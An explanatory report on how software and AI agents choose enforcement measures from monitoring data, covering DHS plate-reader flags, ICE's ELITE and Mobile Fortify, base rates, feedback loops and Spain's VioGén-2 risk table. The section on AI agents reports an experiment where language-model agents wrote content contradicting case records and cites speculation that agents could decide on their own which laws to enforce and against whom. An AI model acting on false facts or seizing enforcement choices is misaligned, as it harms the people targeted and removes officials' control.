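# When AI chooses enforcement and crime-prevention measures from monitoring data, and which choices should stay with human officials

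## What it means for a machine to choose a measure against a person

Public authorities enforce rules and prevent crimes partly through measures against particular people, such as fining a driver, stopping a car, fitting an ankle tag or detaining a suspect. Officials used to choose the measure themselves after looking at the case. Software now does part of that work, and sometimes all of it, using monitoring data, which are records of what people do or where they are. Authorities collect these records through cameras, number-plate readers, location tags, official registers and online surveillance. A machine chooses a measure when its output determines what happens to the person. This can be true even when an official signs the decision, and it does not imply that the machine intends anything.

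In some cases, such as Dutch speeding fines, the machine hardly makes a choice. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how these fines worked after a reform in 1990. A roadside camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data into a computer, and a central collection agency's system turned the file into a fine and sent it out. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit was the same whatever the circumstances. No official looked at the case unless the driver appealed.

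An official may have to decide whether a man on bail for threatening his former partner should wear an ankle tag. The law permits either choice. The official has to weigh the danger to the woman against the tag's effect on the man's job and family life, and ask whether an order to stay away from her would be enough. Two conscientious officials could read the same file and reach different decisions.

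The fine is a bound decision, meaning that the law fixes the outcome once the authority has established the facts. The tag calls for discretion. The Council of Europe's *Recommandation n° R (80) 2* (1980) defines a discretionary power as one that leaves an authority some latitude to choose between several legally sound solutions. Mohr Siebeck's *Ermessen der Verwaltung* (2025) explains that German lawyers distinguish between discretion over whether to act at all and discretion over which permitted measures to take. The official in the bail case has both. This discretion covers only the consequence, so the official may not decide as he pleases whether the man really made the threats.

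He also may not use that latitude however he likes. Lord Lester, a British peer, went through the principles of the same recommendation in a question to the government (Hansard, *HL Deb 20 July 1995 vol 566 c40WA*, 1995). Under these principles, an authority must keep to the purpose for which it holds the power, be objective and impartial, and consider only relevant factors.

If the camera misreads a plate, there is a correct reading to check against, but in the bail case a program could have every fact right and still choose a measure that a sensible official would reject.

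### From monitoring data to appeal

The process that leads from monitoring to a measure has several steps, and a different person or program may make the choices at each. First, a system uses monitoring data to produce a flag, an output that singles out a person, vehicle or address for attention. It may add a risk score, a number or level that estimates how likely someone is to commit or suffer a harm. Next, a person or program selects a measure. A table, formula or model that turns the flag or score into a particular measure is called a selection rule. Officers or machines then carry out the measure, and an official or a court may review it afterwards, on appeal or otherwise.

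Real systems skip or combine steps. The Dutch fine involves no risk score, and its selection rule is a list of tariffs. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that a US Border Patrol program scans the agency's number-plate records, marks vehicles as "suspicious" from their driving patterns and flags them for officers to pull over. The flag both identifies the vehicle and selects the measure, a stop. The officer can presumably still let the car pass, but the software picked it out, and the officer may know little about why.

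### Five degrees of automation

The machine's share of the choice also varies. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a 2026 review of research on government by Putri and Syahrina, uses a scale of four types that A. K. Boos proposed in 2024: the algorithm prepares information, suggests a decision, carries one out unless a human intervenes, or replaces the human. For enforcement, it helps to add ranking as a separate level, because an inspectorate with time for fifty visits will not reach the address ranked five-hundredth, even though no official decided to leave it out.

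1. **The system informs.** An app maps "potential deportation targets" for agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, as Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, recounts.
2. **The system ranks.** Dutch software gives risk scores for illegal renting, and officials decide whether to investigate.
3. **The system recommends.** By the early 1980s a Dutch computer proposed the decision on each student's grant, and an official accepted or rejected it.
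4. **The system decides unless stopped.** Polish employment offices used software to profile job-seekers, and staff overrode it in fewer than 4% of cases.
5. **The system decides alone.** The Dutch camera fine is the standard example.

A system's actual place on this scale may differ from its official one. The Dutch grant officers were formally responsible for every application, yet Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they merely pressed a button. The low override rate in Poland is harder to interpret, because it would also appear if staff usually agreed with the software. Putri and Syahrina infer from it that formal authority gave staff little practical power. They add that the profiling used criteria absent from the legislation, such as a job-seeker's willingness to commute long distances.

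Authorities have a reason to place their systems low on the scale. The US Department of Homeland Security avoids classifying AI tools as high-risk by arguing that a human reviews their output, a defence Froude calls a fallacy.

### From the street to the designer's desk

Under the legal definition, officials have discretion where a statute grants it. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that discretion extends much further, and that police officers, welfare workers and other staff who deal with the public directly make policy as well as carry it out. Rules do not settle every case, and these staff work under pressure and uncertainty, so they develop routines and coping devices. In a passage that Bovens and Zouridis quote, Lipsky wrote that these "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

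Dutch speeding enforcement before 1990 fits the description well. A patrol stopped the car, and an officer spoke to the driver. The officer could let the driver off with a warning if the driver seemed likely to heed it, and otherwise wrote a ticket. A prosecutor could later lower the fine or drop the case. For contrite drivers, the policy in practice was to let them go, although no statute provided for it.

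Officials' discretion could be unfair. In the old Dutch student-grant office, officials decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

Bovens and Zouridis trace how computerisation moved this power away from front-line staff. The grant office got its first machines in the mid-1960s, to store records and print letters. Printing from templates required fixed categories of decision, which determined what information the office needed and let it standardise how it collected that information. Each automated step forced the office to formalise the step before it. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks typed in forms while the computer made the decisions. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level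 bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, which both the grant office and the fines agency were becoming around 2000, those clerks are no longer needed. The remaining staff design and link systems, manage the process, or answer questions and complaints.

Someone still has to turn the statute into a decision tree, which means defining its vague terms and choosing which databases to connect. On this account, the designers and the legal staff who advise them are the new street-level bureaucrats. They can also misread the law, and the system then repeats their error in every case it applies to. An administrative court, for example, later rejected the grant system designers' reading of the rules on travel expenses.

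Bovens and Zouridis see both gains and losses in the change. With a program deciding, no official can be swayed by looking out of the window to see who came by car, but decisions also become more rigid. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but after 1990 the law no longer allowed it. Their remedies include hardship clauses for unusual cases and public access to the decision trees. They also cite a study of expert systems by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson (2000), which found better legal quality where the software supported the whole decision and most errors where it supported only part, because officials then relied on it too heavily. If that holds generally, a partly automated office could do worse than either a human one or a fully automated one.

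The theory is explicitly limited to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws of the form "if this, then that". Laws that only list the interests an official must weigh are much harder to program. The theory leaves open whether policing would develop in the same way.

### What 21 studies found

The evidence since then supports the general idea, but unevenly. Putri and Syahrina searched one database for open-access studies in English and found 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025, 13 of them on welfare and public health. That is a small sample of a large literature. *Research on digital discretion* (Johansson, 2025) reviewed 168 articles on how digital technology affects front-line officials.

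Staff lost the most discretion in employment services, where their work already consisted of sorting people into categories. Swedish officials described themselves as operators of the system, and in Poland the important choices passed to the policymakers who designed the scoring. In welfare, staff mostly kept the unusual cases, which involved missing data, conflicting records or appeals. With SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, officials no longer decided whom to investigate, because risk profiling had preselected the cases. Some staff resisted in unplanned ways. American child-welfare workers, for example, raised payments to foster families by changing the scores they entered.

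Licensing offices and courts generally used software to prepare the file and left the final decision to a person. But this preparation also influences people's judgment. In one court study, paralegals correctly identified the judge's decision 67% of the time without the system and 48% with it.

The review's finding that officials kept the most discretion in policing deserves little weight because it rests on a single study. That study looked at an advisory system for Dutch national security, whose users regarded it as non-binding and rejected the idea of becoming rubber stamps. A decision-maker who consults such a system is in a different position from a patrol officer who receives an alert to stop a flagged car.

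In *Automation and discretion*, a survey of 549 Dutch inspectors, de Boer and Raaphorst (2023) found that automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had. It also made their enforcement style both more legalistic and more accommodating, but the loss of perceived discretion did not explain that change. So how much discretion inspectors feel they have lost is a poor guide to how automation has changed their enforcement.

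### Agents that can read the file

Most of this research concerns software that applies rules, categories or scores that people set in advance, which is why it was easy to automate the speeding fine but not the ankle tag. General AI agents are new in 2026. They are programs built on large language models that pursue a task through many steps by themselves. Such an agent can read a case file, including the officer's notes and the letter from the man's employer, weigh its contents, write a decision and, if someone gives it access, carry the decision out. Language models could also do more limited police work. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 policing tasks in England and Wales that they could perform, along with 17 risks.

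*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) suggests that AI agents could look for tax evasion, or watch street cameras for traffic violations and issue the citations. In time they might decide for themselves "which laws to enforce, how, and against whom". They would then exercise both parts of discretion, whether to act and which measure to take, and would also set enforcement priorities, as police chiefs and prosecutors do now. Kolt says the article mixes description with speculation.

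In the shift from street to system, the designers of the Dutch fine put their choices into a table that a citizen could in principle read. An AI agent moves the choice back to the individual case, where Lipsky found it, but the agent makes it instead of an official. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) similarly argues that, unlike earlier automation, language-model agents "exercise discretion themselves", without the caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge.

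Their experiment gave ten models simulated public-service files, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's ward plan, and recorded 2,400 runs. Under open instructions like "Do what you want", the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the agents were told to summarize the files, 86.0% of runs produced something and only half read the records first. In additional runs that asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see what needed doing, it worked on a pending issue in 87% of cases and wrote something that contradicted the records in 35%. None of the scenarios involved enforcement, and the models were mostly small or well behind the best of late 2026, so these rates are a weak guide to what a current agent would do with a bail file. The two failures measured, leaving a case untouched and acting on wrong facts, would matter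 much more in a bail case.

Authorities today miss most minor offences because they lack the staff to find them. Kolt argues that capable AI agents, working at superhuman speed and scale, could allow "perfect enforcement", in which the state detects and penalises even the smallest infraction. Civil disobedience would become harder, and people might be penalised under a law before they could challenge it in court. A company or authoritarian government that controlled the agents would gain great power over everyone else. Many agents would probably run on the same few models, so one model's bias could affect many agencies at once.

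An AI agent capable of enforcing every rule would not necessarily do so. If it had real discretion, it could let a driver off with a warning, as the Dutch patrol officer did. Whether it would do so depends on its training and instructions, which the driver would probably not have seen.

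## How monitoring data turn into suspicion of one person

Software can single someone out by matching records or by searching for patterns. Matching compares a record with a list, as when a camera reads a number plate and a computer checks whether the car is stolen. A pattern search starts without a suspect and searches everyone's records for behaviour that the authority associates with offenders. EPIC (2025), a US privacy organisation, notes that data mining once left a person to decide what a pattern meant, whereas predictive systems both find and interpret patterns. A false match identifies the wrong person, and an identity document may expose the mistake. A pattern search can flag a driver who did make an unusual trip but had an innocent reason for it, which checking the number plate again will not reveal.

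In 2025 and 2026, four systems that agencies of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use for this work became public. Most details about them come from journalists, leaked manuals and court testimony, because the agencies publish little.

### Driving patterns

Border Patrol license plate readers photograph passing cars, and software turns each plate into text and attaches a location. A record can also include the car's make and model, the state of registration, the date and time, and sometimes a picture of the people inside, according to a 2020 DHS document cited in The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026). *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that the agency also used readers belonging to the Drug Enforcement Administration,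 local police and private companies. One company, Flock Safety, for a time gave it access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states.

The agency uses repeated sightings to work out what it calls "patterns of life" and looks for abnormal routes, including ones that seem to avoid official checkpoints. Agents have treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. Tau and Burke could not establish how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. A person reviews the flag, and agents may then ask local police to stop the car. One former official compared the system to the hunches agents used to form in the field, but with better technology.

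*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles in September 2025 as she drove from New Orleans towards Florida. He said he was with the FBI and that her travel patterns were suspicious. His screen showed a heat map of the United States with circles where cameras had recorded her car, and a click brought up a photograph of her plate. He had thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans because he had no sightings of her there, so a gap in the camera coverage counted against her. A pamphlet from a whiskey museum put him at ease. This is Knowles's own account, and it is unclear whose software the officer was using.

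Court records support accounts of two stops in Texas. In 2022 Border Patrol asked sheriff's deputies to stop Alek Schott. He had driven from Houston to a town near the Mexican border, stayed overnight and gone to a business meeting with a colleague. The deputies held him for more than an hour and found nothing. In February 2025 a police officer stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver, for going 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, after Border Patrol said his truck might contain contraband. The truck contained none, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors never charged him. His employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

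Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the Associated Press that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under strict policies and constitutional protections. It would not describe specific operations. Supporters also hope the cameras will help find missing children.

### Financial patterns

*A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, published by the technology news site 404 Media in September 2026, describes Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. It reports that the teams analyse people's financial activity and pass intelligence to local police, who then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

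The main evidence is a DHS document that Kyle Olson received as a defendant in a Montana criminal case. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes the document. A Border Patrol analyst searched "law enforcement-sensitive databases", found financial patterns that he associated with the drug trade, looked up Olson's criminal history and sent the results to a state highway patrol sergeant. The sergeant stopped Olson, giving an obstructed number plate as the reason. Olson now faces charges of driving under the influence and possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

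The published extracts describe a human analyst's work and do not show whether software picked Olson out first. Cushing (2026), in *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units*, goes well beyond those extracts in alleging that the government feeds bank records to an algorithm in bulk. CBP declined to say what financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, its spokesperson called the teams' work "intelligence-informed analysis". 404 Media identified teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors. Police found drugs in Olson's case, but one find is little evidence of how often the teams are right, because nobody outside the agency knows how many other stops they prompted.

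### Addresses and faces

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) maps deportation targets with ELITE, an app from the software company Palantir. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* describes a user guide in which an officer draws a shape on a map to see the potential targets inside it. Selecting one brings up a dossier with a photograph, a date of birth, an address and an "address confidence score" out of 100, such as 98.95 or 77.25. The score depends on which source supplied the address and how recent it is. One source is the federal health department, and Fortune (2026) reports that the data include records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

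A score of 98.95 therefore means that the person probably lives at that address. It is not evidence that ICE is allowed to deport them, and the guide tells officers to confirm that separately before acting. It is also not publicly known whether the scores are true probabilities, in which case about 77 of every 100 addresses with a score of 77 should be correct.

Officers nevertheless treat it as one. An ICE officer testified about an October 2025 raid in Woodburn, Oregon, where lawyers say agents arrested more than 30 people. He said that ELITE estimates how many people live in an area and how likely they are to be there, and that officers prefer a dense area to a house with one pin and a likelihood of "like 10 percent". This makes sense if the aim is to make many arrests. If twenty targets each have a 50% chance of being there, officers can expect to find ten, but the estimate does not help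 them tell which of the people leaving an apartment block are those ten. The raid began from an ELITE lead, and the officer did not know what data the tool's recommendations were based on, according to Laperruque.

The agency describes something much narrower. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in DHS's public inventory of AI systems, says that the AI only extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants. It adds that officers validate the results and that these are not a "principal basis" for decisions about people, a criterion on which the main US safeguards depend. This may accurately describe the language model inside ELITE, but it leaves out the map, which helped the officers in Woodburn decide where to go.

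ICE's other tool, Mobile Fortify, identifies people from their faces. An officer points a phone at someone, and the app sends the photograph to a CBP matching service. Such software converts a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to those of stored photographs, so a match means that the similarity is above some threshold. If there is no match, the officer can try a photograph of the person's fingerprints. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that officers then see a name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

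How much weight officers should give a match is in dispute. DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, another inventory entry, refers to "possible matches". But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status that let an officer ignore a birth certificate. This is Thompson's account, not a published policy. If it is accurate, ICE trusts the app more than does CBP, the agency that built it. CBP checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match, according to a coalition letter from EPIC (2025). According to 404 Media, a CBP official testified that the app had returned two different names for one woman detained in Oregon, both wrong.

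ICE put the app into use in May 2025. In January 2026, DHS's AI inventory still listed the app's testing, impact assessment and appeal process as "in-progress". FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that by July DHS had generally filled in such entries for its high-impact systems, but it also quoted policy analysts who wanted to know what had happened in the meantime.

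### Why most flags for a rare crime are wrong

None of these agencies has published how often its flags are right, and most flags could be wrong even if a system rarely flags innocent people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 drivers are smuggling something, and that a system flags 90% of the smugglers and 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 smugglers and 9,999 innocent drivers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. This happens because the base rate, the share of all drivers who are smugglers, is so low.

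Expressing the same result as odds shows how much a second check can help. Before any flag, the odds that a given driver is a smuggler are 1 to 9,999. The system is 90 times as likely to flag a smuggler as an innocent driver (90% divided by 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, making them about 1 to 111. A second flag, from an equally accurate check, multiplies them by 90 again, making them about 81 to 100. This holds only if the second check is independent, meaning that an innocent driver flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other innocent driver to be flagged by the second.

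| Checks the driver must fail | Smugglers left | Innocent drivers left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two, independent | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 81 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Two, using the same data and the same rule | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

An analyst who opens the flagged record and sees an overnight trip to the border learns nothing new, because that trip is why the system flagged the car. A second program that uses the same plate records will probably also flag a travelling salesman by mistake. The agents who watched Schott also knew about the hotel and the colleague, but those facts would count against him only if smugglers stay in hotels and meet colleagues more often than business travellers do. Knowles's pamphlet was a better check because it came from outside the camera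 network.

Some checks only look independent of the tip that prompted them. Reason (2025) reports that officers searched Schott's truck after saying a dog had alerted to drugs in it, and found none. A handler who has heard that the driver is a likely smuggler can unintentionally cue the dog, in which case the alert is partly a result of the tip.

The base rate also depends on which roads the system monitors. If one driver in a hundred on a remote road is a smuggler, a driver flagged once by the same system has an almost 50% chance of being one. This is the best argument for limiting such a programme to known smuggling routes, but the Border Patrol has expanded its monitoring, with cameras that cover traffic to and from Chicago and Detroit.

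Officials give very different accounts of how often these stops find contraband. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme found it 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After the fruitless search of Schott's truck, the deputy, Joel Babb, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". In the example with a million drivers, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent driver in 63,000 to achieve a success rate of 85%. To achieve the 10% that Babb's remark implies, it could wrongly flag about one in 1,200. The former agent may have reported the 85% honestly, but it reflects both the software and his own experienced selection, perhaps on roads with far more smuggling than average.

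In face matching, a bigger database gives more chances of finding a stranger who looks similar. If each comparison had a one-in-ten-million chance of a false match, searching 200 million photographs for someone who was not in the database would produce about 20 false matches. The real error rate depends on the threshold for declaring a match.

### Records that send the police back

Authorities usually use their own records to estimate how common a crime is and where it occurs. Police record crime where they are sent, so if those records determine where they go next, the system's predictions can become self-confirming.

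Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) simulated predictive policing in Oakland, California, using police records of drug crimes and the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police. A national survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few largely poor and non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% wherever they were sent, the gap between the algorithm's forecasts for those places and for the rest of the city kept growing.

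*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign and colleagues, 2018) uses an urn of coloured balls to explain how patrol data can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhood. Each colour stands for one of two neighbourhoods. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to that neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. In the long run, a neighbourhood with only slightly more crime than the other gets nearly all the patrols. The loop can be corrected by giving a discovered crime less weight when the patrol was very likely to be sent there. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the loop but does not remove it.

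Both results come from simulations, and they apply best to offences like drug possession, which police mostly discover by looking. They apply less well to burglary, because victims report it regardless of where police patrol. ACLU of Colorado (2025) extends the argument to face databases and risk assessments, which often rest on the same historical records. This extension is plausible, but the report restates the mechanism without measuring the size of its effect in a current system.

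For the plate readers, the feedback loop would have to work differently. A camera photographs every passing car, so sightings do not depend on whom the police already suspect, but seizures do. If agents refine their idea of a suspicious trip by studying the trips on which they found contraband, they leave out smugglers who drive like commuters and so are not stopped, and the programme looks more effective than it is. CBP has not disclosed whether it learns from seizures in this way or corrects for the missing cases.

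### Whether a flag is enough for a stop

Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a US police officer may stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion, which must be based on specific facts that the officer can state. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard. In the plate-reader stops, officers mostly cited a traffic offence, so they did not have to show that a flag amounts to reasonable suspicion. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Whren v. United States* (1996), whatever the officer's real motive, as long as there are grounds to believe that the offence took place. Babb said in a deposition that under the Texas Traffic Code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Officers also often keep the flag out of their reports.

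Defenders of the flag can cite Supreme Court precedents. Reasonable suspicion can arise from a combination of innocent acts, and guilt need not be more likely than not. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Court upheld the stop of a man who had paid cash for a flight from Honolulu to Miami, stayed only 48 hours and travelled under what seemed to be a false name. It did not matter that these facts also fitted an agency's profile of drug couriers. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the Court upheld a Border Patrol stop that began when a roadside sensor detected a minivan on a back road that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), it accepted that a drug dog's good record in training or certification can be enough reason to trust its alert. Defenders could argue that a flag with a tested hit rate deserves similar treatment.

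But the agent in *Arvizu* also watched the driver and his passengers himself, and the Border Patrol has published no test of its flags. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), the Court held that a profile was too broad to justify a stop because it described too many innocent travellers: people arriving early in the morning from a city known for drugs, with little luggage. This is the base-rate argument, and it also applies well to a quick trip to the border. Laperruque calls suspicion that an AI system generates "synthetic" and warns that it is replacing evidence and human review. The objection is strongest where the officer cannot say what the flag is based on. Babb knew only that federal agents watched travel patterns and had "a lot of toys". Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer may rely on another agency's request only if that agency had reasonable suspicion itself, so a court would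 still have to ask what the analyst knew and how the algorithm worked.

Recent cases bear on the question but do not settle it. In October 2026 Stanley reported that a Texas jury had sided with Schott in his lawsuit over the stop. Deputies had claimed that he drifted over a lane line, but dashcam footage showed that he had not. Without the traffic offence, little was left to justify the stop except the federal tip, but a jury's verdict does not bind other courts. In *United States v. Woods* (2026) a federal judge in Montana upheld a stop that followed a watchlist alert, but the agents had also found a false name on a train ticket and a traveller who matched the man they were expecting.

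The Woodburn raid led to a preliminary injunction in February 2026, summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The injunction bars immigration agents in Oregon from making civil arrests without a warrant unless the arresting agent first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape before the agent can get a warrant. The government has appealed. The injunction does not rule on ELITE or Mobile Fortify, but neither an address score nor a face match is evidence of whether someone is likely to escape.

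## How a score is tied to a measure

When a system flags a car, the obvious measure is for the police to stop it. But an authority can often respond to a risk in several ways, and a selection rule has to connect the score to one of them. Two such rules are fairly well documented. Spanish police use one to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The British Home Office has used the other for people on immigration bail whom it tracks by GPS.

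### From a form to a risk level

The Spanish system, VioGén, began in 2007, and by January 2025 the police had used it for more than 831,500 women and 7.1 million risk assessments. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) sets the rules for its successor, VioGén-2, which took effect on 30 June 2025.

The officer who takes up the case, never the woman herself, fills in a form of risk indicators, marking each one "yes", "no" or "don't know". The indicators cover the present and past violence, the man, the woman, her children and any aggravating circumstances. The officer should check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and the man, and should finish the form before the woman leaves the police station. The system automatically assigns a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme. Officers can redo the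 form as they learn more, but must settle on a final version within 72 hours.

That version goes to the judge and the prosecutor in a report that lists every indicator and the resulting level. Certain answers add a warning. One warning marks a case "of special relevance", meaning it could turn lethal. Others are added when children may be in danger or the man has a record of violence against other women.

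The form produces a score, cut-off points turn the score into a level, and a table matches the level to measures. The ministry fixes the form, the cut-off points and the table in advance. VioGén-2 does not use machine learning, and its cut-off points do not change as cases accumulate.

### What each level brings

The measures in the table are mandatory and start at once. Each level adds to the ones below it.

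| Level | For the woman | For the man | Reassessments after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A 24-hour police contact number, information on a mobile alarm service, advice on protecting herself and her online accounts, and calls or visits from the police | A request to hand in his weapons if he has a gun licence. If a court has imposed restrictions, the police explain them and tell him they are monitoring the case | Within 60 days if court restrictions are in force, otherwise within 90 |
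| Medium | An interview in person, occasional patrols at her home, her work and her children's school, an escort to court if there may be a risk, and a place in a shelter if appropriate | Regular checks that he is obeying the court's restrictions, and an interview when he is on leave from prison | Within 30 days |
| High | Talks about moving elsewhere if the police have not found the man, and advice to delete her social media profiles and change her phone number | Occasional interviews, frequent random surveillance of his movements, and a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
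| Extreme | Permanent protection by officers in person, a watch at the children's school, and advice to create a new digital identity | Intensive control of his movements until he is no longer an imminent threat | Within 72 hours |

The police first reassess a medium, high or extreme case after the court's first ruling on a restraining order or other protection, and must do so within 15 days of the original assessment. After that, the intervals in the table apply unless a new incident occurs. If the man breaks a court order or the woman makes a new complaint, the police start again with the full form.

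The table requires the police to ask prosecutors for a tag at the high level, or at medium in a case of special relevance. The choice between a tag and a milder restriction therefore stays outside the system, but the table determines which cases raise that question automatically. The police put other measures into effect themselves, so a man's level may lead officers to follow his movements even though nobody has convicted him.

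Small differences in the answers can therefore greatly change a woman's protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line between medium and high risk lies at 20 points. A woman with 19 points gets occasional patrols, and after the first reassessment the police reassess her risk at least every 30 days. With 20 points, the later reassessments come at least once a week, and the police must watch the man often and ask for a tag. One indicator marked "don't know" could account for the difference, which is presumably why the Ministerio del Interior urges officers to use that answer as little as possible. If the formula treats "don't know" as "no", a hurried interview can lower the woman's risk level.

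Cut-off points also ration police time, whether or not the designers thought of them that way. The Observatorio Estatal de Violencia sobre la Mujer's *Mujeres víctimas de violencia en la pareja o expareja con atención policial* reports 101,962 active cases on 31 December 2024, excluding Catalonia and the Basque Country. Of these, 849 were at the high level and 12 at the extreme level. More than 12 women reach the extreme level in a year, because the police reassess these cases within days and many presumably move down. Keeping one officer with a woman around the clock takes about four and a half full-time posts at 37.5 hours a week each, so 12 women need about 54 officers. If the designers had set the top cut-off so that 1% of active cases were extreme, about 1,020 women would have needed this protection on that day, requiring some 4,600 officers. A police unit that cannot provide what the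 table requires must tell its superiors and record the problem in the system, rather than quietly doing less.

### Why "no risk detected" disappeared

The older system had a fifth level, *no apreciado*, which meant that the form had detected no particular risk. At the end of 2024 it applied to 43,595 active cases, or 43% of the total. The ministry abolished it in VioGén-2 because some women rated at this level were assaulted again, sometimes seriously, and the name did not fit those cases.

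The two labels are also based on different comparison groups. *No apreciado* stood for the risk to any woman in the general population. The new low level stands for the risk to an average woman among those who have reported violence, accounting for some further risk factors. "Low" therefore means low for a victim of partner violence, and does not mean that the woman is about as safe as her neighbours.

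It is less clear how much more the police now do for these women. Under *no apreciado*, a woman received the same help as anyone else who makes a complaint, plus advice on protecting herself, and the police reviewed her level every three months. The wait is practically the same for a woman at the new low level without court restrictions, who is reassessed within 90 days. She is now also entitled to a contact number that somebody answers at night. Much of the rest of the change is the level's new name, which matters if judges and the women themselves act on it.

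### An override that works in one direction

Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but they may not lower it. The ministry's description of the officer as making the final decision, in agreement or disagreement with the system, is therefore only partly true. On the scale of five degrees of automation, the level VioGén-2 assigns stands unless an official overrides it. In practice, officers accept that level in the great majority of cases.

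The restriction is easy to justify. If the level is too low, a woman may die. If it is too high, police waste time and a man is put under surveillance he may not deserve. An officer who wrongly lowered a level would also be making the worse mistake on little evidence, perhaps because the woman seemed calm or the man was polite. The ministry warns that victims often play down the harm or defend the man. But this caution also burdens the man. If he takes a job at the other end of the country, the officer cannot lower the level for that reason.

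Officers can also take a case off active monitoring at any level if the man is in prison, one of the two has gone abroad, or something similar makes protection unnecessary. They must record the reason and inform the court and the prosecutor. They can close a low-level case if no court restrictions are in force, they judge that the conditions for another assault are absent, and the police have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed her after the court's decision. The woman can give up protection at the low or medium level if no court order is in force, but not at the high or extreme level.

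The answers on the form also leave room for judgment, for example about whether a threat was serious or whether a man's jealousy counts as controlling behaviour. An officer who thinks a level is too high cannot lower it but could go back and mark an indicator differently, much as the American child-welfare workers did with their scores. It is not known whether Spanish officers do this, but the ban on lowering the result gives them a reason to.

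After the first assessment, the police report a periodic reassessment to the court only if the level has risen. A judge who restricted a man's movements when the woman's level was high may never learn that it has fallen to low, unless the judge asks for a new assessment.

### The British tag review

Immigration bail is the British alternative to locking up people whom the government may detain in order to remove them from the country. Under *Immigration bail (accessible)* (2025), the guidance that Home Office staff follow, each grant of bail must carry at least one condition, such as living at a certain address, reporting regularly or wearing an electronic monitor. Breaking a condition can lead to a fine or imprisonment. For people facing deportation, the Immigration Act 2016 generally requires electronic monitoring unless it would be impractical or would breach their human rights.

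The Act sets no limit on how long monitoring may last. The Home Office accepts in its *Equality impact assessment* that a tag fixed to the body may not be appropriate in the long term for people who pose no significant risk of harm and have kept to their conditions. It introduced a device for them to carry instead, which checks their identity by fingerprint. The device is milder only in that it is not fixed to the body. People who carried it told researchers that it vibrates at random up to ten times a day and that they have about a minute to scan a finger, according to Medical Justice's *Annual review of GPS tagging in the immigration system, 2023*. A missed scan counts as a breach, which the Home Office then reviews.

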